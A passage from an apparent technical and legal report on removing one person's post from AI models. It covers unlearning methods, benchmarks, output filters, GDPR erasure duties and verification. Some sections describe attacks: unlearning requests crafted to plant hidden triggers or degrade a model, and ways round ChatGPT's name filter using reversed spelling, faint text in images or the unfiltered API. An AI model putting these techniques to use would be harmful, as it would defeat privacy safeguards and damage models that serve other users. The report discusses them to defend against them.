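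Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ever trained on Ana's post, and inspects the weights to find out. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.1, inspecting the weights can raise that estimate to 52.5% at most. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%. If ε is 5, the limit is over 99%, so the guarantee gives Ana very little protection.

This definition comes from *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019), which explains why it isn't enough for the new weights to be close to those of a retrained model. Some models have a weight that stays at zero unless they are trained on one particular example. If a removal method shrinks that weight to 0.001, the model is almost identical to a retrained one, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was in the training data. A certified method therefore adds random noise to hide such traces.

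### Removing an example with one Newton step

Training a simple model means finding the weights with the lowest loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training data. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, removing one example moves the bottom of the bowl slightly. Guo and colleagues estimate where the new bottom is with a single Newton step:

new weights = *w* + *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*

Here *w* stands for the current weights, *g* is the slope of the removed example's loss at those weights, and *H* is the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples.

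For example, suppose a model predicts *y* as *w* × *x* and has learned from three examples, with (*x*, *y*) equal to (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 8). The sum of the squared errors is lowest at *w* = 3. To remove the last example:

1. Calculate the slope of its squared error at *w* = 3, which is 2 × 1 × (3 − 8) = −10.
2. Calculate the curvature for the other two examples, which is 2 × (1<sup>2</sup> + 2<sup>2</sup>) = 10.
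3. Add −10 ÷ 10 to the old weight, which gives *w* = 2.

Retraining on the other two examples would also give 2. The step is exact here because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. With most other losses the curvature varies, so the step lands slightly off the new minimum, and the size and direction of the error could reveal something about the removed example. Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. Each removal uses part of a fixed error budget, and when the budget runs out the developer has to retrain.

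In a test on film reviews, a removal took 0.07 seconds, while retraining took about a minute. A model that classified photographs of scenes could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but making this possible lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In both tests, the method covered only a simple final layer on top of a network already trained on public data. Unusual examples were also harder to remove.

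### Extending the guarantee to neural networks

The Newton step doesn't carry over to a large language model. The loss of a deep network has many valleys instead of one bowl, and Ana's post may have affected which valley training ended up in. Training also usually stops before it reaches the bottom. And the curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

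Recent work has relaxed some of these assumptions and found new problems. According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), high-dimensional models need at least two steps to remove even one example accurately enough. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how researchers have applied Newton steps to neural networks by adding a penalty that makes the loss bowl-shaped near the current weights. It also shows that the approximation breaks down when the removed examples are not a random sample. Erasure requests are unlikely to be random, since people are more likely to ask about forum posts than about technical manuals.

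Two other papers loosen the mathematical requirements but still don't cover deep networks. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the models before and after removal to be arbitrarily far apart, but still requires a bowl-shaped penalty. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) fits the noise to the example being removed instead of the worst possible example. If the original training was also noisy, the paper's full proof covers only ridge regression, a simple linear method.

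Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss altogether. Their method is noisy fine-tuning:

1. Scale the weights down if their overall size exceeds a limit.
2. Train the model further on the retain set only, capping the size of each update and adding random noise to the weights.
3. Once there has been enough noise to satisfy the (ε, δ) bound, train normally to recover accuracy.

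This training never uses the forget set, so the developer can delete Ana's post before training starts. The training does need the retain set, which is everyone else's data.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, removing a random tenth of the training data with ε set to 1. On a standard set of small photographs, the method took 10 passes through the data to bring the larger network to 40% accuracy, while retraining from scratch took 18. Reaching 50% took 23 passes instead of 30. The saving was smaller in a harder test with 100 categories, where the method took 32 passes and retraining took 34.

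They acknowledge that very large models will be difficult. The noise added to each weight stays the same size, but its combined effect grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 20,000 weights to 7 billion would make that effect about 590 times as large. A follow-up, *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026), tries to limit the damage to accuracy. But a May review of the field, *SoK* (2026), still treats large models as a barrier that certified methods have not overcome, so for now no certified method can remove Ana's post from a large chatbot.

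### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Most methods for language models fine-tune the model to minimise a combination of losses. Xu and colleagues describe three parts: a forget loss, a retain loss that preserves the model's other abilities, and sometimes a penalty for moving far from the original weights. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes each word of Ana's post less probable. It has no natural stopping point. The loss it increases is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the text, and this can grow without limit as *p* approaches zero. The algorithm therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the post, which damages the rest of the model.

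Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to slow down by itself. It minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) × log(1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>),

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the original model gave the text, *p* is the current probability, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. If *r* = *p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>, each update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2*r*<sup>β</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>β</sup>). At the start *r* is 1, so the two methods make the same update. Suppose the developer is removing a 50-token passage with β set to 0.1, and the probability of each token has fallen from 0.99 to 0.6. The multiplier is then about 0.15. The model is already very unlikely to produce the whole passage, and NPO has almost stopped pushing.

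### Editing internal representations

Before a language model predicts a word, each of its layers converts the text into a list of numbers called a representation. Some unlearning methods target these representations instead of the model's answers. RMU, a method from 2024, adjusts a few layers so that text from the forget set produces a random representation, while other text produces nearly the same one as before.

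*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) moves the representation of a person's name towards those of names that the model doesn't know. Its forget set is every training passage that contains the name. For Ana, this would go wrong in the same way as searching the training set for her name.

Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts small adapters between the layers. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), an adapter initially passes its input through unchanged, and only the adapter is then trained, so unlearning takes little compute. But if the developer publishes the model with the adapters as separate parts, anyone who downloads it can remove them.

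*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) needs about 70 statements to remove a person, covering ten aspects such as their birthday. For famous people, these can come from Wikidata. For a private person, the developer would have to collect ten kinds of personal data to erase one post.

### Forgetting and lost ability in tests

The best-known benchmark, TOFU (2024), consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to remove between 1% and 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning, so researchers can easily train a comparison model without the removed ones. The main scores are forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's answers differ from the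 comparison model's. Model utility combines the unlearned model's performance on the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

MUSE, also from 2024, tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures forgetting and general ability, and also checks whether an outsider can still tell that the text was in the training data and whether a method still works with large forget sets and several requests in a row. Most methods available at the time did badly on these additional tests.

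Forgetting can still make a model less useful. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss on the smallest TOFU task, which removes two authors. Both methods raised forget quality from 0.001 to 0.165, high enough that the test no longer detected a difference from the comparison model. But model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.33 with gradient ascent and to 0.30 with NPO. A developer would normally add a retain loss to prevent some of this damage.

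A good forget score can also depend on how the tester words the question. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (November 2026) gives an example in which a model was supposed to forget the name of an invented writer from Taipei. After unlearning with NPO, RMU and two other common methods, the model still gave the name in answer to a reworded question. The paper's own method avoided this. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason for a developer to test Ana's post with more than one prompt.

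Successive requests are harder to handle because each round of unlearning can damage the model a little more. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method stayed stable over four successive removals of news articles, while the strongest competing method collapsed. But a large developer could receive four requests in an hour, so it would do better to collect requests and remove the data in batches, as with retraining.

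### How removed knowledge returns

Unlearning may only make a model less likely to reveal something that its weights still contain. Xu and colleagues call this behavioural suppression. Since 2024, several groups have found that a little further training often brings back removed knowledge, sometimes most of it. Training on related text can be enough, even if that text doesn't include what was removed. The amount that returns varies widely with the method and the model.

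Compression can have the same effect. People often round a model's weights to a small number of possible values so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can cancel these changes. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 at the nearest tenth.

This matters most for published models, since people who download them routinely compress and fine-tune them without intending to recover anything. So under the EDPB's test, a developer that checks only the uncompressed model hasn't shown that Ana's post is out of reach. A developer that runs its own chatbot has more control because it can do the unlearning after all other training and test the compressed version it uses. But it has to repeat the test whenever it updates the model.

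### The text a developer has to hold

Most of these methods train on the very text they are meant to remove:

| Method | Does it use Ana's post? | Other data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step | Yes | The curvature of the loss on the other training data |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Only to find and delete the copies | The retain set |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | Usually a sample of other text |
| NPO | Yes | The original model's probabilities, and usually a sample of other text |
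| Editing representations | Yes, or a set of statements about her | Usually a sample of other text |

If the post is still in the training set, the developer doesn't need any new data. It can use its own copy and delete it after unlearning and testing. If the developer has deleted its training set, it would have to download the post again from the forum or ask Ana for it. Li and colleagues warn that text people send in for unlearning can leak, and that a developer can't easily tell whether it concerns the sender.

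It might seem safer to ask Ana for everything the model could know about her, but an experiment by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, suggests the opposite. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors. Then they used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten, either alone or together with five facts that the model had never learned. The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers:

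| | Five facts in the request | Five known facts left out | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Request with known facts only | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Request with five unknown facts added | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

When the request contained only facts the model had learned, the learned facts left out of the request became less probable by about the same amount as facts about unrelated authors. The unlearning had therefore damaged the model in general without spreading to the other facts it had learned about the person. Adding facts the model had not learned hardly improved the removal and did much more damage. A developer that asks for a full list of personal details therefore collects more data and may end up with a worse model. It should instead find out which details the model can reveal and remove only those.

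### Working from a name or the model's own answers

Some methods use the model itself to produce the forget set. Kim and colleagues call theirs CONFS. It works as follows:

1. Give the model a person's name and ask what it knows.
2. Split the answers into single facts, and ask follow-up questions about the things they mention, such as the year of a book.
3. Turn each fact into a question and answer.
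4. Ask the model each question several times, and discard those that it answers inconsistently.

The researchers then ran ordinary unlearning methods on the remaining questions. On TOFU, gradient ascent with this CONFS forget set lowered the probability of the answers to be removed from 0.99 to 0.37, while using the original data lowered it slightly further, to 0.30. The probability of the answers to be kept fell to 0.62 with CONFS and much further, to 0.33, with the original data.

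CONFS uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to split up the facts and write the questions. If another developer did this for Ana, it would send OpenAI whatever its model had revealed about her illness. The developer may be able to use its own model instead. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), forget sets that a model wrote for itself worked about as well as those from a stronger model in some tests but not all. The tests covered topics such as Harry Potter, not private individuals.

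Li and colleagues' method, MAGE, starts from a name or a one-sentence description. It asks the model about the person ten times and keeps the people, places and works that come up in at least 20% or 30% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. It then asks about each of those and builds questions from the links between them. It also writes questions about related people, so that the developer can train the model to keep answering those. In a test that used NPO to unlearn famous people, a measure of how much the model still revealed about them fell from 0.68 to 0.33. The score for closely related knowledge also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40, so the model lost much that was not about the target. For the invented TOFU authors, MAGE recovered details such as birth year and book titles but missed gender and the parents' jobs, and any details it misses stay in the model.

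MAGE also worked almost as well when many of the recovered statements were false. Kim and colleagues found that unknown facts caused damage, but those facts were foreign to the model, whereas MAGE's false statements came from the model's own answers. This is encouraging for cases like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's, where the statement to be removed is itself made up.

Ana's name is a poor starting point. If the developer prompted the model with it, the model would mostly describe the politician, and the developer would then erase accurate information about a public official without removing Ana's post. Adding a description would help, but a specific enough one might have to mention her illness. Both studies used celebrities and invented authors, so they don't show how well a description separates two people with the same name. The developer could instead prompt the model with the post's opening line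 and build the forget set from the continuation. Ana asked for the removal of one text, which *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as much easier than removing everything about a person.

### Memory-Coupled Unlearning

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, describe a method for image models that doesn't retrain on the original photos of the person making the request. The models in their tests look at a photo of a face and predict features such as hair colour, or an age group. The developer has to prepare for removal in advance:

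1. It trains the model, then averages the model's representations of each person's photos into a prototype, a list of numbers that stands for that person. It stores all the prototypes in a separate memory.
2. When the model receives a new photo, it compares the photo with every prototype, blends the prototypes according to similarity, and adds some of the blend to its own representation before predicting.
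3. When someone asks for removal, the developer deletes their prototype from the memory.
4. It then briefly retrains the model on other people's photos and one new photo of the requester. This training makes the model less confident about the requester's photo when it can't use the memory.

"Data-absent" therefore means only that the last step doesn't use the original photos. The method still needs a new photo, everyone else's photos and a prototype of every person in the training set.

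Fan and colleagues tested it on three collections of face photos. The table shows how accurately the models made predictions about the removed people, and the AUC of a membership inference test afterwards (0.5 is chance):

| Photos and people removed | Before | Retrained without them | After the method | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, 20 people | 70.2 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 0.56 |
| CelebA-HQ, 50 people | 72.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 0.51 |
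| CelebA, 5 people | 69.3 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 0.40 |
| CelebA, 10 people | 79.5 | 77.4 | 75.0 | 0.55 |
| MUFAC, 5 people | 86.2 | 50.9 | 82.0 | 0.52 |
| MUFAC, 10 people | 95.6 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 0.53 |

The method was up to 54.8 times as fast as retraining, not counting the time needed to build the memory. The AUCs look good on the whole. But in the MUFAC tests, the model was still far more accurate on the removed people than a retrained model was, which suggests that it kept much of what it had learned from their photos. Fan and colleagues don't claim that the method removes everything, and they tried only one kind of attack.

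The memory is also a privacy risk because it indexes everyone in the training set. Fan and colleagues regard the prototypes as sensitive but did not test whether someone could reconstruct faces from them.

Shared names add another risk because the developer finds the right prototype through an identity label. If the labels were names, Ana and the politician might share a prototype, and deleting it would remove both. Numbered labels would avoid this, but the developer would still have to work out which number was Ana's, probably by comparing her new photo with the stored prototypes. Fan and colleagues did not test what happens if the photo is unclear or shows the wrong person. The method also wouldn't help with her post, because they have tested it only on images and the developer must build the memory before the request arrives.

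### Requests designed to damage a model

When a developer unlearns text that a stranger sent in, it is training its model on that text. Li and colleagues review several ways to abuse this. A request can contain many ordinary words, so that the model learns not to answer when it sees them and fails on harmless questions from other users. A request can also plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave or brings the removed knowledge back, or it can include someone else's data.

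The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives an idea of the possible damage, although it didn't simulate an attack. When the unlearning requests included facts that the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about unrelated authors fell from 0.66 to 0.41. An attacker could easily invent such facts. But these requests covered 20 authors at once on a fairly small model, and the unlearning used no retain loss, so a single request to a large developer would probably do much less damage.

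The simplest defence is to unlearn only text that the developer finds in its own training set or that its model produces. This stops invented facts without burdening honest people. It doesn't stop someone who posted the harmful text online before the developer scraped it, and Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspecting the forget set may not reveal a careful attack. So the developer should also use a retain loss that covers ordinary language, and test the new model on everyday questions before releasing it. If the model has become worse, the developer can go back to the old weights and split the batch to find the request responsible.

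None of this justifies stricter identity checks, because checking a passport doesn't show how the text will affect the model. Identity checks could help when a request covers someone else's data, but that is ordinary impersonation, and a code on the source page is a better defence.

A developer that receives a suspicious request can also skip the unlearning, filter the text for now and leave it out of the next full training run. This avoids most of the danger because the model never trains on the request. An attacker could still plant two texts that cancel each other out and then ask the developer to remove one.

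## Output filters, and copies of the model

A developer that can't retrain its model for Ana, and doesn't trust approximate unlearning, can leave her post in the weights and use an output filter to keep it out of the chatbot's answers. The filter is a component outside the model that blocks some personal data. It is quick to add and easy to remove, but it protects Ana only where somebody runs it, and people who have their own copies of the model can run them without it.

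### Three places to put a filter

The developer can check the user's prompt, any text the chatbot retrieves, or the answer.

A prompt filter checks each prompt before it reaches the model. It could block prompts that combine Ana's name with words about health. But it has to predict the model's answer from the prompt alone, and the prompt that makes the model output Ana's post is the post's opening line, which may mention neither her name nor her illness.

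A filter on retrieved text removes pages before the model reads them. This is the easiest place to protect Ana, because the developer can block three web addresses without storing her name, and the model can't paraphrase a page it never receives. The filter doesn't change what the model learned in training.

An answer filter checks the model's text before the user sees it, so it can catch the post whether it came from the weights, a web search or the user's own messages. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still generating it, so the filter has to delay the text briefly or cut the answer off partway.

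Small changes in wording can defeat a filter that looks for exact text. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a language model from repeating its training data word for word. The model still produced near copies, sometimes without special prompting. A filter for Ana's post should therefore look for close matches too.

### A general rule or a blocklist

A filter can apply a general rule to everyone, such as masking all phone numbers, or it can use a blocklist. The CNIL prefers a general rule for systems that aren't meant to produce personal data, and accepts a blocklist only where such a rule isn't adequate. To apply the rule, it suggests software that finds names and similar details in the answers and replaces them with pseudonyms.

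With a general rule, the developer stores nothing about Ana, and people who don't know that the model has memorised their data get the same protection. A blocklist, however, collects data about people who wanted something hidden. An entry pairing Ana's name with her illness would be health data, and a thief could find it much more easily there than among billions of web pages.

Finding personal details automatically is the easier part of a general rule. In 2016 Dernoncourt and colleagues tested a neural network on patient notes, and it found about 97% of the identifying details in one collection and 99% in another. Chatbot answers vary far more than patient notes, so a filter for them may well do worse. Even at 97%, if misses were independent, an answer that names Ana three times would have about a 9% chance of leaving at least one mention unmasked.

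Masking names isn't always enough. If a user asks about Ana by name and the chatbot replies "She has been ill for years", the answer contains no name to mask, so the filter has to check the question and the answer together.

Deciding which details to block is harder, because a chatbot that masked every name couldn't answer questions about politicians. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 answers about named people reveal something private about a private person, and that a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It would stop 95 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the blocked answers would be harmless.

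The developer could limit the rule to details a chatbot rarely needs to give, such as home addresses and the health of people with no public role. This would cover Ana, as long as the filter could tell her apart from the politician.

### The names ChatGPT refused to produce

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it wouldn't write the name "David Mayer". It gave an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media found that it did the same for Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, two law professors. Users soon found that it also did this for Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

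Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests that the name of Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first that ChatGPT blocked. Hood threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the misconduct. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. By the middle of that year ChatGPT would no longer output his name, which also blocked the true story that reflected well on him.

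The filter seems to have checked answers as well as prompts. According to 404 Media, asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered it, although the prompt didn't contain the name spelled normally. The filter was also clearly outside the model. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, points out that it affected only the consumer apps, not OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, so anyone using the API could ask about the same people without the block.

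Users could easily discover who was on the list by trying names until a chat broke off. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* reports that the investor Justine Moore found at least six more names, several belonging to people who had filed GDPR erasure requests. ZME Science reports that Scorza, then a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had posted that he filed such a request.

However, a blocked name was not proof of a request. Turley said that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him, while the name of Mark Walters, who did sue, worked normally. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, but declined to comment on whether this was related to an erasure request. A developer would do better to give the same reply about every name, because if it denies a connection to a request for some names and declines to comment on others,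 people will draw conclusions from its silence.

Outsiders could also exploit the block. Riley Goodside, who worked at the data company Scale AI, found that someone could write "David Mayer" in faint letters inside an image and make ChatGPT stop without the user knowing why. Ars Technica adds that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages.

Many people are called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. A block on Ana's name would do more damage. In the earlier example, her name appears on 40,000 pages in the training set, and only two of them are copies of her post. If users' questions followed the same pattern, about one blocked answer in 20,000 would protect Ana. Nearly all the others would hide information about a public official with the same name, and people would probably suspect the official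 of having asked for the block.

The developer can avoid most of this by blocking the passage instead of the name. It would store a few sentences from the post in coded form, and when an answer matched one, the chatbot would generate a different answer instead of stopping. Questions about the politician would work as before, and someone who tried Ana's name would notice nothing unusual. If someone typed in the first line of her post, the chatbot wouldn't continue it, but that is true of most posts on the web.

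### Keeping the post out of future training

A developer can use a similar list, called an exclusion list, to keep data out of its next training set. It has to keep each entry for as long as it promises to exclude the data. For a company that regularly scrapes the web, that could be forever, so Ana's deletion request would leave a permanent record, though the developer can at least keep that record small.

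The three web addresses would be the simplest entry. But anyone who stole a list of such addresses could find the pages that people most wanted to hide. Ordinary hashing would help little, because the thief could hash every address in a public web archive and look for matches. A keyed hash is safer because it mixes a secret key into the calculation. Nobody can test guesses without the key, which the developer can store separately.

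Addresses also miss copies on new sites. To catch those, the developer could store a fingerprint, a keyed hash of ten consecutive words from the post. At the next scrape, software would calculate the same hash for every run of ten words and remove the passages that match. Suppose another site copies the post and changes one word in 20 at random. Each ten-word run has a 60% chance of surviving unchanged, so the developer would miss 40% of such copies with one fingerprint, but only 1% with five from different parts of the post.

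With five short strings, the developer could therefore catch most copies without storing Ana's name, her email address or any readable mention of her illness. This method would miss translations and thorough rewordings, but so would a word-for-word comparison with a full copy of the post. The list doesn't need to be linked to her request. If she wants to check that the developer is still excluding her post, she can send the post's address again and the software can recalculate the fingerprints.

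A developer that doesn't scrape health forums needs only a list of websites, not of people. BVDW's *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), a position paper from a German association of digital companies, describes leaving out sensitive sources as existing practice. Skipping the forums wouldn't keep out copies of their posts on other sites, so Ana might still need an entry.

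The CNIL encourages tools that let people object before anyone collects their data, similar to the opt-outs that copyright holders use. A shared list would save Ana from writing to every developer. But every developer would need the key to use the list, and a key held by dozens of companies is much easier to steal.

### Whether hiding is erasing

BVDW argues that rights are better protected at a model's output than inside the model. It compares this to the CJEU's decisions on search engines, under which a search engine may have to remove a link even though the page stays online. The argument has some force, because the harm to Ana would come from people reading about her illness.

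But the comparison has a weakness, because an AI developer both holds the weights and runs the chatbot. When Google delists a newspaper article, the newspaper may have its own reasons to keep it, such as press freedom, and the person can take those up with the newspaper. With a chatbot, there is no separate publisher whose rights would justify keeping the post in the weights. BVDW also claims that a developer can't delete data from a language model after training. It's true that a developer can't edit out individual records, but it can retrain the model without them.

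Germany's data protection authorities disagreed in a joint paper, the DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024). They concluded that filtering answers is not generally erasure under Article 17, because the data behind an answer may still be available to the model in a form that someone can link to a person. They accept that filters can help protect people. A leaflet on BLM's website omits "generally" and denies that filtering erases anything. Hamburg's authority belongs to the DSK, but its own paper implies that the weights contain nothing to erase.

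noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects to hiding on similar grounds. In an earlier complaint, noyb had asked OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could only block the data on certain prompts. noyb argues that the GDPR applies to data a company uses internally as much as to data it shows to others. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that complaint was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

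The GDPR's structure also suggests that hiding data doesn't count as erasing it. Article 18 gives people a separate right to restriction, under which a controller keeps their data but mostly stops using it. A filter resembles restriction more than erasure. If hiding data counted as erasure, it would be hard to see why the law needs both rights.

According to OpenAI's help page, "erasure", "right to be forgotten" and "objection" requests all go through one process, which stops information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The page contains no promise to change the training set or the weights. This description is fairly candid, but someone who asks for erasure might reasonably expect more.

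Where the CNIL accepts a filter instead of retraining, the developer must show that people can't get around it. The CNIL still describes filters as leaving the data in the model, so a developer may sometimes comply with the law by hiding data without erasing it. But Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that filters can be much more than an emergency measure, and they cite documented ways to get around them.

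The CNIL's position is reasonable if the developer keeps the filter only until replacing the model with one that was never trained on the post. Otherwise Ana depends on the developer to add the filter to every new product, and the unfiltered API in 2024 shows how easily a company can leave the filter out.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would write a similar compromise into the GDPR for sensitive data, including health data. Under the proposed Article 9(5), reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (2026), a controller that identifies such data in a training set or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller would instead have to prevent the data from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. The Commission's explanation, quoted by Pinsent Masons, gives re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort.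 Hiding data could therefore become the usual remedy when a model has memorised it.

Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) read the exception more narrowly, as covering only data that remains despite a controller's diligent efforts to keep it out. The duty to remove data also starts only when the controller identifies it, so a developer might prefer not to look, though it couldn't claim ignorance after Ana sent the address of her post. The institutions reached a provisional deal on the AI half of the Omnibus in May 2026, according to Truth on the Market, but this clause is in the unfinished half, which amends the GDPR.

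### Copies outside the developer's control

A developer that publishes the weights could publish the filter too, but anyone could switch it off. If the filter used a blocklist, every downloader could also learn from it who had asked for erasure. Keyed hashes wouldn't prevent this, because the filter needs the key to work, and downloaders could use the key to test names against the list. The developer could therefore safely publish only a filter that applies a general rule and doesn't list individuals.

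The proposed Article 9(5) might not allow a developer who publishes a model's weights to rely on an output filter. Anyone with the weights may be able to extract the data the model memorised, so publishing them arguably makes that data available to third parties.

If the weights contain Ana's data, the developer's duty to inform others depends on how it shares the model. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

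| How others use the model | What the developer must do for others' copies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | Nothing, because it has the only copy | Removing the data in the first place |
| The developer gives it to particular companies | Inform each of them, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19) | Getting them to replace very large files |
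| Anyone can download it | Take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, given the technology and cost (Article 17(2)) | Finding out who has it |

A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending a corrected version to 1,000 companies would mean transferring 140 terabytes, which is expensive but possible. Reaching everyone who has downloaded a popular public model is impossible, since people have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times.

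Besides contracts that require the latest version, the CNIL suggests that developers log who downloads a dataset and encourage people to delete old versions. LexBlog recommends restrictive licences for open models. These measures help with companies that cooperate, but a developer is unlikely to notice if someone still runs an old version on their own computer.

Article 17(2) covers only erasure. If Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked for a correction instead, the developer of a published model would still have to inform the recipients it knew about, but it would have no equivalent duty to try to reach everyone who had downloaded the model.

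People also fine-tune published models, merge them with others and publish the results. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derived models "models in the dark" when nobody has enough information to trace them. Each company in the chain usually knows only the companies it deals with directly. If each could reach 60% of the companies that took the model from it, a notice would reach only 22% of the models three steps away. Fixing a derived model also doesn't change the original. Ana might complain to a small company whose chatbot reproduces her post, and that company could fix only its own version.

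The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod to trace such connections. It shows which models any open model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, was built from, and which models have been built from it. According to the CNIL's *AI* (2026), the data now update weekly, and a full search takes about 20 seconds. Genmod can't show private copies or models published elsewhere. A model built from one that memorised Ana's post may have inherited the post, but Genmod can't confirm this, because further training can weaken what a model has memorised.

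Correcting the original model doesn't correct the models derived from it either. Each company that fine-tuned the original would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. The more widely the developer distributes a corrected model, the more people can compare it with the old one to recover the removed data, as in the attack by Wu and colleagues. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore warn that large-scale updates may not be desirable.

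### What a notice reveals

If the developer tells 500 companies that Ana wants a post about her illness erased, they all learn that she is ill. Article 17(2) requires the developer to take steps to tell other controllers that someone has asked for erasure, but it doesn't require the developer to name her.

A company that has only the model doesn't need to know about Ana. The developer can tell it to replace version 3.1 with version 3.2 by a certain date, and one notice can cover 1,000 requests.

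A company that has the training set needs to know which passage to delete. If it and the company sending the notice use the same numbered dataset, a record number is enough. The recipient can use the number to find and read the post, but it already had the post, so it learns only that somebody wants the record deleted.

Publishing a new version of the dataset is riskier. The CNIL recommends telling people about new versions, but anyone with both versions can compare them to find everything that people asked to remove. The developer can make this comparison much less useful by also deleting duplicates and dead pages, so that most of the missing pages are unrelated to erasure requests.

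Under Article 19, Ana can also ask the developer which companies received her data. She may want to write to any that ignore the notice, but her letter would give her name to a company that might not have connected her with the post. She could send the web addresses through a privacy group instead.

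## Checking that the data has been removed

Suppose the developer tells Ana that it has removed her post. It could be making any of three claims:

- It deleted the three copies from the training set.
- The model no longer reveals the post.
- The model is as if it had never trained on the post.

Any of these outcomes can be achieved without the others. Deleting the copies doesn't change a trained model, a filter can hide the post while the copies remain, and a developer can retrain the model but forget to delete a backup of the old training set. Xu and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence for each outcome, and treat a claim as unsupported if a required test is missing.

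| Claim | Who can check it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The copies are gone from the training set | An auditor or a regulator | The stored files and backups, and a record of which files the developer trained on |
| The model doesn't reveal the post | Ana in part, an auditor or a regulator more thoroughly | The chatbot for Ana; the model without its filters for the others |
| The model is as if it had never trained on the post | An auditor or a regulator, by checking the procedure | The training code, data and records, or a cryptographic proof |

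An auditor needs the developer's permission to access data and equipment, while the GDPR lets a regulator demand that access. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that there is still no standard way to verify unlearning. Many available tests can catch an honest developer's mistakes, but far fewer can catch cheating. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, describes the honesty of companies that offer unlearning as often questionable.

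Ana can't check the training set herself, but an auditor can search it for a sentence from her post. The auditor should also search the backups, because the EDPB's report on erasure lists deletion from backups as a recurring problem. The search covers only the files that the developer shows the auditor.

### Prompting the model again

Ana can repeat the prompt that used to bring out her post, but she should count the matches before the removal as well as after. Suppose the chatbot continued the post in 20 of 100 attempts before and in none of 100 afterwards. If the true rate were still 20%, the chance of seeing no matches would be about 1 in 5 billion, so something has changed. The new rate could still be as high as 3%, though, and she can't tell whether the developer changed the weights or added a filter.

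An auditor can run a better test by switching off the filters and web search and directly calculating the probability that the model generates the post. This test uses the compressed version of the model that the chatbot runs on.

Ana already has the text, so nobody else needs to keep a copy for her test. But the chat service may store her prompts, so she should turn off training on her chats if she can and delete the chats afterwards.

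### Comparing the old and new models

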